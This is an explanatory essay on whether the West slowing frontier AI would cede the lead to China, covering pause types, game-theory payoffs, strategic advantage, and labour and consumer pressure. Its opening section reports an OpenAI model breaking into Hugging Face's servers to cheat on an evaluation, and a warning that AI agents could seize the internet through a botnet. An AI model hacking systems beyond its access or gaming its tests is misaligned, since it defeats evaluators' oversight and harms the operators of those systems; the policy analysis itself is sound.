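# Can the West slow China's AI programme by holding back its own?

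## What is being proposed, and why China decides the argument

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI do most of that work. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Zhipu AI (maker of GLM) and Alibaba. The Americans are ahead. On the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points in November 2026 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes as its baseline the research group Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the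 American frontier by about seven months on average.

People who want this work slowed worry mainly about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an important AI system, and misuse, in which someone with bad aims uses a capable system for, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control stopped being a purely theoretical worry in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to cheat on an evaluation (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. The July break-in and the growing share of AI research done by AI helped change his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within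 six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

### What people mean by a pause

People often use "pause", "freeze", "slowdown" and "pacing" for different measures. NPR's story about a freeze, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, lists Amodei among the executives who support slowing AI development somewhat, but Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Three measures are worth distinguishing.

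In a full halt, developers stop training new frontier models, but the public can keep using existing ones. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has called for a negotiated halt of this kind, in which the United States and China would stop training and releasing new models until both governments could ensure that AI will not escape human control.

A limit on compute or on AI-run research would slow development without stopping it. Compute is the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems, and a government could cap how much of it goes into frontier work. Limits on AI-run research are narrower. They target what researchers call recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each new model speeds up work on the next. A compulsory wait between finishing a model and using it to develop the next one sets a minimum length for each turn of the loop.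 Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post.

Release delay is the mildest of the three. A company finishes a model but spends longer testing it before releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) discussed the White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. That plan would have a similar effect across the industry. ChinaTalk does not count release delay as pacing, since capabilities inside the laboratory keep growing. Delay gives a company time to build defences against misuse by customers. It does much less about loss of control inside the laboratory,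 and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, with no customer involved.

The choice of measure also matters for the contest with China. A cap on compute slows the leader's own progress, whereas a release delay only postpones rivals' access to its newest models. A person can therefore consistently think a cap reckless and a delay harmless.

### Whom each kind of restraint binds

Restraint is unilateral when one side slows or stops frontier development without a matching commitment from its rival. In the argument about China, the sides are countries or blocs, but much of the news in 2026 was about individual companies.

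Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei called this very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A company that pauses alone therefore loses ground to its American competitors well before Chinese models catch up. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", and says it makes such decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories keep comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily verify a pause either. Tech Trenches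 notes that Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for both the original start date and the delay, although the blog's author believes the date did move, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

Binding all American companies would address the problem of domestic competition, but it would probably require a law, or at least government backing. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult, and NPR reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) over an alleged illegal deal to slow down. Amodei's plan would also cover frontier companies in other democratic countries, which here means all Western states with such companies. That would take considerable diplomacy, and it would still be unilateral restraint towards China, because Beijing would have promised nothing.

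Conditional restraint is an offer by one side to slow or stop if the other does the same. It binds nobody until the other side accepts. Anthropic's earliest slowdown pledge took this form, with rival companies in place of China. Tech Trenches dismissed it as a promise "that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always decline.

Coordinated restraint means both sides slow or stop under terms that each accepts and can check. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would bind both governments and, through them, every laboratory on their territory. Rice's freeze is one example. The difficult part is checking compliance, and NPR quotes Amodei as saying that any such deal would need either "ironclad verifiability" or terms so limited that cheating would not be a mortal military threat.

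### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual objection to unilateral restraint has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other talks, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

The West and China are now in the two rooms. Each can slow down or continue, which makes four possible outcomes. In the table, 4 is a side's favourite outcome and 1 its least favourite, with the West's number first. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so a 4 does not mean twice as good as a 2.

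| | China slows | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **West slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **West continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the West gets 3 by slowing and 4 by continuing. If China continues, the West gets 1 by slowing and 2 by continuing. Continuing is better for the West in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for China. Both therefore continue and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together.

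If only the West holds back, the outcome moves from the bottom right of the table to the top right. The West falls from 2 to 1 and China rises from 2 to 4. Stopping alone looks foolish because the side that stops gets its worst result, its rival gets its best, and somebody is still building the dangerous systems. John Strand, who owns a security company, made the same point in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, saying that slowing down works only for a side that expects the other to slow down too.

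A conditional offer protects the West from the outcome in the top right corner, because the West slows only if China does. But even after both agree to slow, each is tempted to break the agreement because it still ranks 4 above 3. A breakout (a secret advance by one party to an agreement to pause) therefore benefits the party that attempts it unless the other can spot it in time. This is the reason for the emphasis on terms that each side can check.

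All of this depends on the ranking, which assumes that the side that gets there first ends up much better off than the side that comes second, and that China could keep advancing quickly with nobody ahead of it. If winning the race probably meant losing control of the AI, a sensible government would rank racing ahead alone below slowing together, and continuing would no longer be the better choice in every case.

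### From an open letter to a dispute between governments

The public argument began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Companies were about to cross that threshold, and the leading laboratories carried on. In October 2025 the institute published a statement on superintelligence, AI that did not yet exist and would outperform people at practically every mental task. Its signatories wanted a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Neither proposal was for the West to stop alone.

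In the second half of 2026 the heads of the laboratories joined the argument, and then the two governments did:

- Mid-July: an OpenAI model breaks into Hugging Face during an evaluation.
- 17 July: Xi Jinping presents a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding states and no major Western democracy among them, Hajdari reports.
- Late July: employees of the American frontier companies ask Washington to help develop the means to pace AI-run research; the signatures later pass 1,300, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.
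- August: the White House plans to vet frontier models before wide release.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk side with him.
- By 14 September: President Trump refuses to slow down and China's foreign ministry speaks of "fearmongering", TechRadar reports.
- September: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models.
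- 25 September: the White House announces a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).
- 26 October: Anthropic tells investors, in its filing for a stock market listing, that it has delayed a training run.
- By 11 November: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the dialogue has been set up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet.
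- 30 November: Amodei makes the six-week delay and the 14-day wait widely known in a second essay, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports.
- 30 November: Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people.
- 2 December: senior Chinese advisers on AI reject the American calls to slow down at a forum in Hong Kong, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, who relays the South China Morning Post.

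### The premise and the three positions

The argument about China matters most to people who take the dangers of AI seriously but still do not want to stop, since people who think the dangers are imaginary don't need it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the first reason as being about a pause that China does not join, and asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The question is fair because the answer would show how much of the case against stopping is about China. Even Bauschard (2026), who thinks in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts the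 danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

The worry assumes that a rival that sees leadership in AI as a question of survival will keep building whatever anyone else does. If China is such a rival, no Western halt, strike, protest or boycott would change its course. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, came close to this view when he told the US Senate that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence but "run-the-table dominance" in the most critical technologies. But dominance and survival are different aims, and the difference affects the payoffs in the table. A government that wants dominance may still prefer slowing together to racing, which would make a deal possible. A government that fears for its survival, and is some months behind, may prefer racing to being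 frozen in second place. The two 3s in the top left corner would then be wrong for China, and coordinated restraint would fail along with unilateral restraint.

There are three positions on whether the West should slow down. The first is that it should not stop alone, because that would give China the lead. The second is that the leader can slow down alone and stay ahead. ChinaTalk argues for this on the ground that Chinese laboratories owe much of their pace to drafting, which covers everything a follower gains from the leader's progress: published ideas, cheaper data, theft, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Even sympathisers accept that a leader that slows by more than its lead falls behind, and nobody has settled how big a lead is enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear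 answer. The third position is that only restraint by agreement works, because the danger persists for everyone as long as either side keeps building.

These positions differ on four points. The first is what Beijing wants, which determines whether any offer could tempt it. The second is how far Chinese laboratories depend on American progress, which determines how much of the lead would survive an American slowdown. The third is when a rival would gain by stopping, which depends on the winner's advantage and on how likely each side thinks the winner is to lose control. The fourth is how rivals responded in the past when one side held back first on other technologies; some followed and others took advantage.

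## The case that stopping alone hands China the lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the case against stopping alone very briefly on 8 September 2026, shortly before he was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The remark appears in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from a liberal think tank that wants the two governments to discuss slowing down together. Bessent left several steps out. The whole argument is this:

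1. China will go on building more capable AI whatever the United States does.
2. Chinese laboratories can keep advancing, and eventually take the lead, with no American frontier ahead of them.
3. Coming second is dangerous for the United States and its allies.
4. So an American halt would cost the West its security and make nobody safer, because China would build the dangerous systems anyway.

Bessent relies on the first premise. He was predicting what Beijing would do, and the Center for American Progress points out that his prediction assumes China will not cooperate. If China did cooperate, he might change his answer, or he might still oppose a pause.

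Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg defend the same premise at more length in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, published in July 2026. They argue against treaties, which they expect China to break, but most of their argument also applies to a unilateral halt. China is behind in foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind AI products) and in the hardware to run them, so in their view it gains from "slowing everyone else down" while it tries to speed up. If a signed agreement would restrain only the United States, a halt without one could hardly restrain China. They conclude that America should go "as quickly as possible" to keep "technical overmatch", a clear superiority in military technology. This conclusion goes further than the four steps require, since a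 government can refuse to stop without trying to speed up.

President Trump relies on the third premise. He told CBS News on 13 September that "Who wins AI wins", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, and wrote on social media that "the only one that is happy about" a slowdown is China, NPR reports. He did not say in either remark what the winner gets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more specific in his long 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a paper by two philosophers, cites both claims in order to disagree with him.

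The second premise, that Chinese laboratories could keep improving after American ones stopped, gets the least attention. House Speaker Mike Johnson came closest to stating it when he told CNN on 13 September that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", presumably meaning "overtake". Johnson, Bessent and Trump all took the premise for granted. It is far from obvious, because if Chinese laboratories owe much of their pace to following American ones, they would slow down too once they had nobody to follow.

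Johnson also made an exception for voluntary slowdowns, which is hard to reconcile with his reasoning. If the companies want to slow down, he said in the same interview, "that's fine". According to insider.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, he later told reporters that the companies did not need the government to tell them to slow down, and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and damage the security of every American family. But if every American frontier company slowed down voluntarily, China would gain just as much ground as it would if a law forced them to. His position makes sense only if he expects voluntary slowdowns to be short or to involve only some of the companies. He may have had in mind that a company can change its mind much faster than Congress can repeal a law.

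Step 4 is too strong. Even if all three premises are true, an American halt would delay the most dangerous systems by the months China needed to catch up, and safety researchers could use that time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a better version of the argument on their opponents' behalf. If the rival is racing anyway, most of the danger exists whatever you do. Joining the race adds a little to that danger but greatly reduces the chance that the rival ends up dominating you. On this version, stopping alone brings a little safety and a very large disadvantage, and the argument depends on how large that disadvantage is.

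### What a lead is worth

How much the West would lose by stopping depends on the winner's advantage, or how much better off the first side to develop advanced AI would be than the second. The most extreme estimate is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its owner take over the world. Somebody could gain this lead by building AI that can do nearly all the work people do and running many copies of it. The copies would speed up research and production, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would become military superiority.

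*AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. It divides the effects of AI on a country's power into three: its ability to deter enemies and use force, the resources behind its power, and its ability to understand a changing situation and adapt. A lead in AI could matter in each of these, and in a later negotiation.

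**Cyber operations.** Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that an advanced system could break through an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command and control, the networks through which commanders receive information and give orders. It quotes a report saying that the only country with superintelligence would be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". A country can use software as soon as it has it, without waiting for a factory to build anything, so a lead of a few months is most likely to matter in this area.

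**Weapons.** The most serious worry is that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which relies on the fear of retaliation. Some analysts think AI could locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or make a missile defence that nothing gets through (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A country that could do either would no longer fear retaliation. AI might also help a government or a terrorist group invent new biological weapons. More modestly, it might improve the targeting of ordinary missiles, which could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

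To find a submarine, a navy must combine readings from many sensors and pick out a faint pattern. The same skill would help intelligence agencies notice an enemy preparing for war or see through a deception.

Faster science and more productive factories would make the country leading in AI richer and eventually better armed. This advantage takes longer to use than a cyber advantage, because turning a good design into a working weapon requires building factories, training soldiers and rewriting procedures.

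During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the Americans were ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On this view, a country that stops first gives up the one thing that would have made the other side negotiate. Aschenbrenner similarly wanted Washington to use its lead to set up an international safety regime. But a lead helps in negotiations only if the country that holds it is willing to give some of it up, and a government that says it can never slow down has little to offer.

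Beijing can make the same calculation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the premise that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would have lost power or that China would no longer be a great power. If Chinese leaders do expect that, the first and third premises support each other, because the more the winner stands to gain, the less likely China is to let the United States win. In that case, an American president who tells the world that the winner of AI wins everything also gives Beijing a reason to carry on.

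### Would second place be fatal?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks that people greatly exaggerate the military value of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI loosely enough to include both today's AI and superintelligence. He argues that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. An attacker with superb AI-guided drones would face the same danger.

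To escape nuclear retaliation, the attacker would need either to destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. The first would mean finding every submarine, bomber, mobile launcher and hidden store at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could make it harder with decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs, or send them into its ports on underwater drones.

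Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker one. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with the weaker army can outbid the other if it cares more about what they are fighting over. He therefore sees less reason for "costly or extreme policy measures" based on the fear that China will get AGI first.

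If this is right, the third premise survives only in a weaker form. China could not safely use its lead to conquer the United States, but Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and how much risk Washington would run to defend it is uncertain. Fearon also allows that a side that could find all the holes in its own networks and disable its enemy's networks could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while, though he doesn't know whether that is realistic. If the United States came second, it might lose an ally or a region. That would be serious, but less so than the loss of the free world that Aschenbrenner had in mind, and a government might reasonably accept some risk of it to avoid a large enough risk of losing control of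 AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question instead whether any country could get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. If AI improves through many small levels, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The follower can narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). AI companies score only about two or three on a five-level security scale, and they would need a four or five to keep out the best-equipped government hackers. The follower can also sabotage the leader's data centres, or threaten to bomb them.

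China would face the same obstacles to keeping a lead. If it moved ahead after the West stopped, Western spies could steal from Chinese laboratories, and Western companies could start again, provided they had kept their staff and compute. If leads are hard to keep, a halt is easier to reverse. The American lead is also less valuable, so the West gives up less by stopping.

The two philosophers use this to change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each side gets 3 if both hold back. A side that races alone also gets 3, down from 4, because winning is worth less than people suppose. If both race, each gets 1, down from 2, because racing is more dangerous than people suppose. A side that holds back while its rival races gets 0. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does.

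That is true only in the strict sense. Racing and holding back both bring 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing brings 1 and holding back brings 0. Racing never does worse and sometimes does better, so anyone as sure as Bessent that China won't stop would still choose to continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. They also mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary, so holding back could be the better choice even if the rival is certain to race.

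Supporters of the original argument reply that a short lead could grow if AI begins to do most AI research. Each new model could speed up work on the next, and a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap before the follower had time to steal or copy anything. This is the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no country would have the advantage. Their answer reduces the value of winning, but it does little to reassure a country that has stopped. The United States would suffer along with everyone else if China lost control of an intelligence explosion, and would be far behind if China kept control.

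People who oppose racing have also criticised Fearon's confidence. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, object that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine. They also quote a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon had anticipated a similar objection. He wrote that if we may assume AI has any power that physics allows, no defence is possible and the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere. In that case, racing to build it would make little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

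False beliefs about a lead could be dangerous too. In the volume they edited for RAND and Perry World House, Kreps and colleagues draw on Karl Mueller's chapter to make the point that even if AI can never make a disarming first strike possible, a government that fears its rival is about to achieve one may attack first. This gives Washington a reason to worry about appearing to fall behind, and it gives Beijing the same reason to worry today, while the United States leads.

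### If the less careful side arrives first

People who worry more about losing control of AI than about national power have their own version of the argument. Several developers are heading for the same dangerous technology, some more carefully than others. If the careful ones stop, they make things worse for everyone, because the careless ones get there first. Aschenbrenner put this more hopefully. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can "cash in" part of it at the critical moment and use the extra time for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

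Stopping could also slow safety research. Researchers need capable models to study because findings about weak models may not hold for strong ones, and they increasingly hope to use AI for some of the research. A laboratory that stops at today's level can study existing models thoroughly, but it can only guess about more capable ones.

Here is an invented example in which the safety version of the argument works. Suppose a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its first superintelligent system, and a careless one has a 30 per cent chance. If the careful developer keeps going, it has an 80 per cent chance of building such a system first. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 10 plus 0.2 × 30, or 14 per cent. If the careful developer stops, the careless one gets there first and the risk more than doubles, to 30 per cent.

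But competition may make both developers hurry. Suppose that racing raises the careful one's risk to 30 per cent and the careless one's to 40. The overall risk is then 32 per cent (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40), slightly more than if the careful developer had stopped and left the other to work without pressure. So the safety version holds only if the difference in care between the two sides is larger than the harm done by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this harm is large. If progress goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, and companies under pressure put more of their staff and computers into making models stronger.

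The argument also depends on the American side being the careful one. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese leaders probably believe the greatest danger of uncontrollable AI comes from an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. There is some evidence for that view, since an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and then to intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. The plan also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly might also help a dictator take power in the United States.

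People who oppose stopping now disagree about what the lead is for. Aschenbrenner sees it as time to use later, while Trump and Johnson talk about it as something to keep. In late September, days after Xi's visit to Washington, Johnson was still saying that the United States would "lose the race to China" if it imposed a moratorium, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*. However large the lead grows, it makes nobody safer from loss of control if the government never uses it. Anyone who argues for a lead on safety grounds should therefore say when the United States would slow down and how far ahead it would have to be.

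### The same reasoning inside Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out which safeguards the company must have before it builds or releases more dangerous models. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models were improving faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. Ordinary competition did not release the company from this promise, but the policy allowed it to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent.

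The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. On this reasoning, a company that paused without such a lead would lose its place at the frontier to developers who might be less careful, and the dangerous models would arrive anyway. This argument follows the same four steps, with rival companies in place of China.

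The new condition is hard to meet. The American frontier companies are so close together that any one of them may seldom have a lead it would call significant. If every laboratory adopted the same rule, none would have to pause while they were level, which is when competition gives them the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic gave up the obligation to slow down, but it can still choose to, as it did later in 2026 when it delayed pretraining by six weeks.

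Anthropic's policy is still less absolute than Bessent's "We can't pause," which applies however far ahead the United States is. The policy leaves room for a company to pause if it is well ahead.

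## What strikes, protests and boycotts can reach

Ordinary people, as well as politicians and chief executives, could stop frontier AI development in the West. Researchers could refuse to do the work, customers could stop buying, residents could block data centres, and voters could elect people who promise a ban. The objection is that none of them has any influence over Beijing. A completely successful campaign at home would produce the unilateral halt that Bessent warned against, and Chinese laboratories would carry on.

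Strikes require workers who can organise without permission from their employer or the state, and boycotts require paying customers who can switch to another supplier. Opponents of a data centre need a court or permit office that can block it, and voters need elections. Few of these conditions for popular pressure exist in China, and as of July 2026 Hajdari saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down voluntarily.

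### Withdrawing skilled labour

The best-known protest in the technology industry was against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract run out in 2019, and promised not to build AI for weapons.

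Google did what its staff had asked, but Maven continued. Palantir, a data analysis company that had worked for the Pentagon for years, took over much of the work, and in 2024 the US Army awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software. The military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. In 2025, Google dropped its promise about weapons.

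Google's staff have had less success since. The company fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud and AI contract with Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, although more than 600 employees objected. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a separate letter urging both companies to resist military pressure to loosen their rules, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

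British staff at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, then tried to form a union. In May, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there supported the plan, and organisers discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving Google's Gemini models. On 12 November, two unions asked a government committee to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays WIRED. By 1 December, Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected a vote soon on whether a union would represent the 1,200 employees in London. The organisers hoped more than half of them would turn out. British law confines even a recognised union's influence to matters such as working conditions, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026).

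Maven may be a poor guide to a strike over frontier AI, though, because the best frontier researchers are much harder to replace. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes a plan based on this. American law gives some protection to two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. They lose that protection if the strike has nothing to do with their conditions, but a company that would struggle to replace a dozen top researchers still has good reason not to fire them.

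Staff at rival companies could also act together. Suppose OpenAI wants to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and tells its researchers that Anthropic will build one first if they refuse. They could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried. If both groups promised, neither company would need to fear that the other would build the model first. The post's author concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build it, and hopes that governments would turn an agreement between unions into an international one. He also thinks staff should act soon, because AI could begin to replace AI researchers as early as 2027, and a strike would put little pressure on a company that no longer needed them.

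Some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a pause in training, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, which relays Axios. But a researcher who leaves alone is easier to replace than a whole team, and has more influence through publicity than through the loss of their work. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days, Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. They had other reasons, including the Hugging Face break-in, so it is hard to say how much his resignation contributed.

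Chinese workers also strike and protest. In November 2022, drivers for Huolala, a haulage platform, held a three-day nationwide strike, largely over a new system for allocating orders (Donoghue, 2025, in *AI Regulation, Development, and Governance*). China Labour Bulletin, a campaign group, recorded about 540 worker protests in the first four months of 2025, according to Li, a student writing for a human rights centre at Harvard.

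Chinese workers have no right to organise independently. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982 and has not restored it. Every legal union must belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which has about 300 million members on paper and is run by the state as part of the Communist Party apparatus. If work stops, the Trade Union Law requires the official union to negotiate for the workers but also to help restart production. In ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, Eli Friedman, a Cornell sociologist who studies the federation, summed up the state's instructions to union officials: "You can’t confront management. You definitely can’t lead a strike."

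Organising a strike in China is dangerous, even though striking is not itself a crime. When workers in Shenzhen tried to form an independent union in 2018, the government cracked down and jailed people. Police arrested Chen Guojiang, who organised delivery riders, in 2019 and again in 2021. In California, by contrast, roughly 14,000 contract guards at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies openly authorised a strike in September 2026, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026).

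An engineer at DeepSeek can presumably still resign. But Astral Codex Ten proposes an agreement between staff at rival laboratories. In China, that would require an organisation outside the official trade union federation, and the state does not tolerate such organisations.

### Withdrawing custom

The largest consumer campaign against an AI company in 2026 began after OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon on terms similar to those Anthropic had refused. On 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent from the previous day, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that tracks app use. This figure doesn't measure the share of users who left.

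QuitGPT, the group behind the boycott, claimed more than 2.5 million participants. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that total included people who had only pledged to leave or shared the news on social media. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if all 2.5 million had been users who left, OpenAI would have lost fewer than 3 in every 1,000.

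Nobody seems to have measured the effect on revenue. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, a blogger estimated the damage if far more users, 10 million, had left. If one in twenty of them paid about $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4 per cent of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was already running at $25 billion a year at the end of February, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on competition in AI markets.

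The boycott may still have had some effect. Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He was also under pressure from employees and the press, so his response can't be attributed to the boycott alone.

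The ChatGPT boycott was a sensible way to punish OpenAI for a Pentagon contract, but it did nothing to slow frontier AI, because the money went to another company working on it. A MediaPost columnist noted that boycotts do best when consumers have alternatives, and then described cancelling ChatGPT and paying for Anthropic's Claude instead. Many others seem to have done the same, since Claude overtook ChatGPT in the App Store (Fortune, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). A boycott of every frontier company would avoid this problem, but customers would have to make a much greater sacrifice by giving up the best products altogether.

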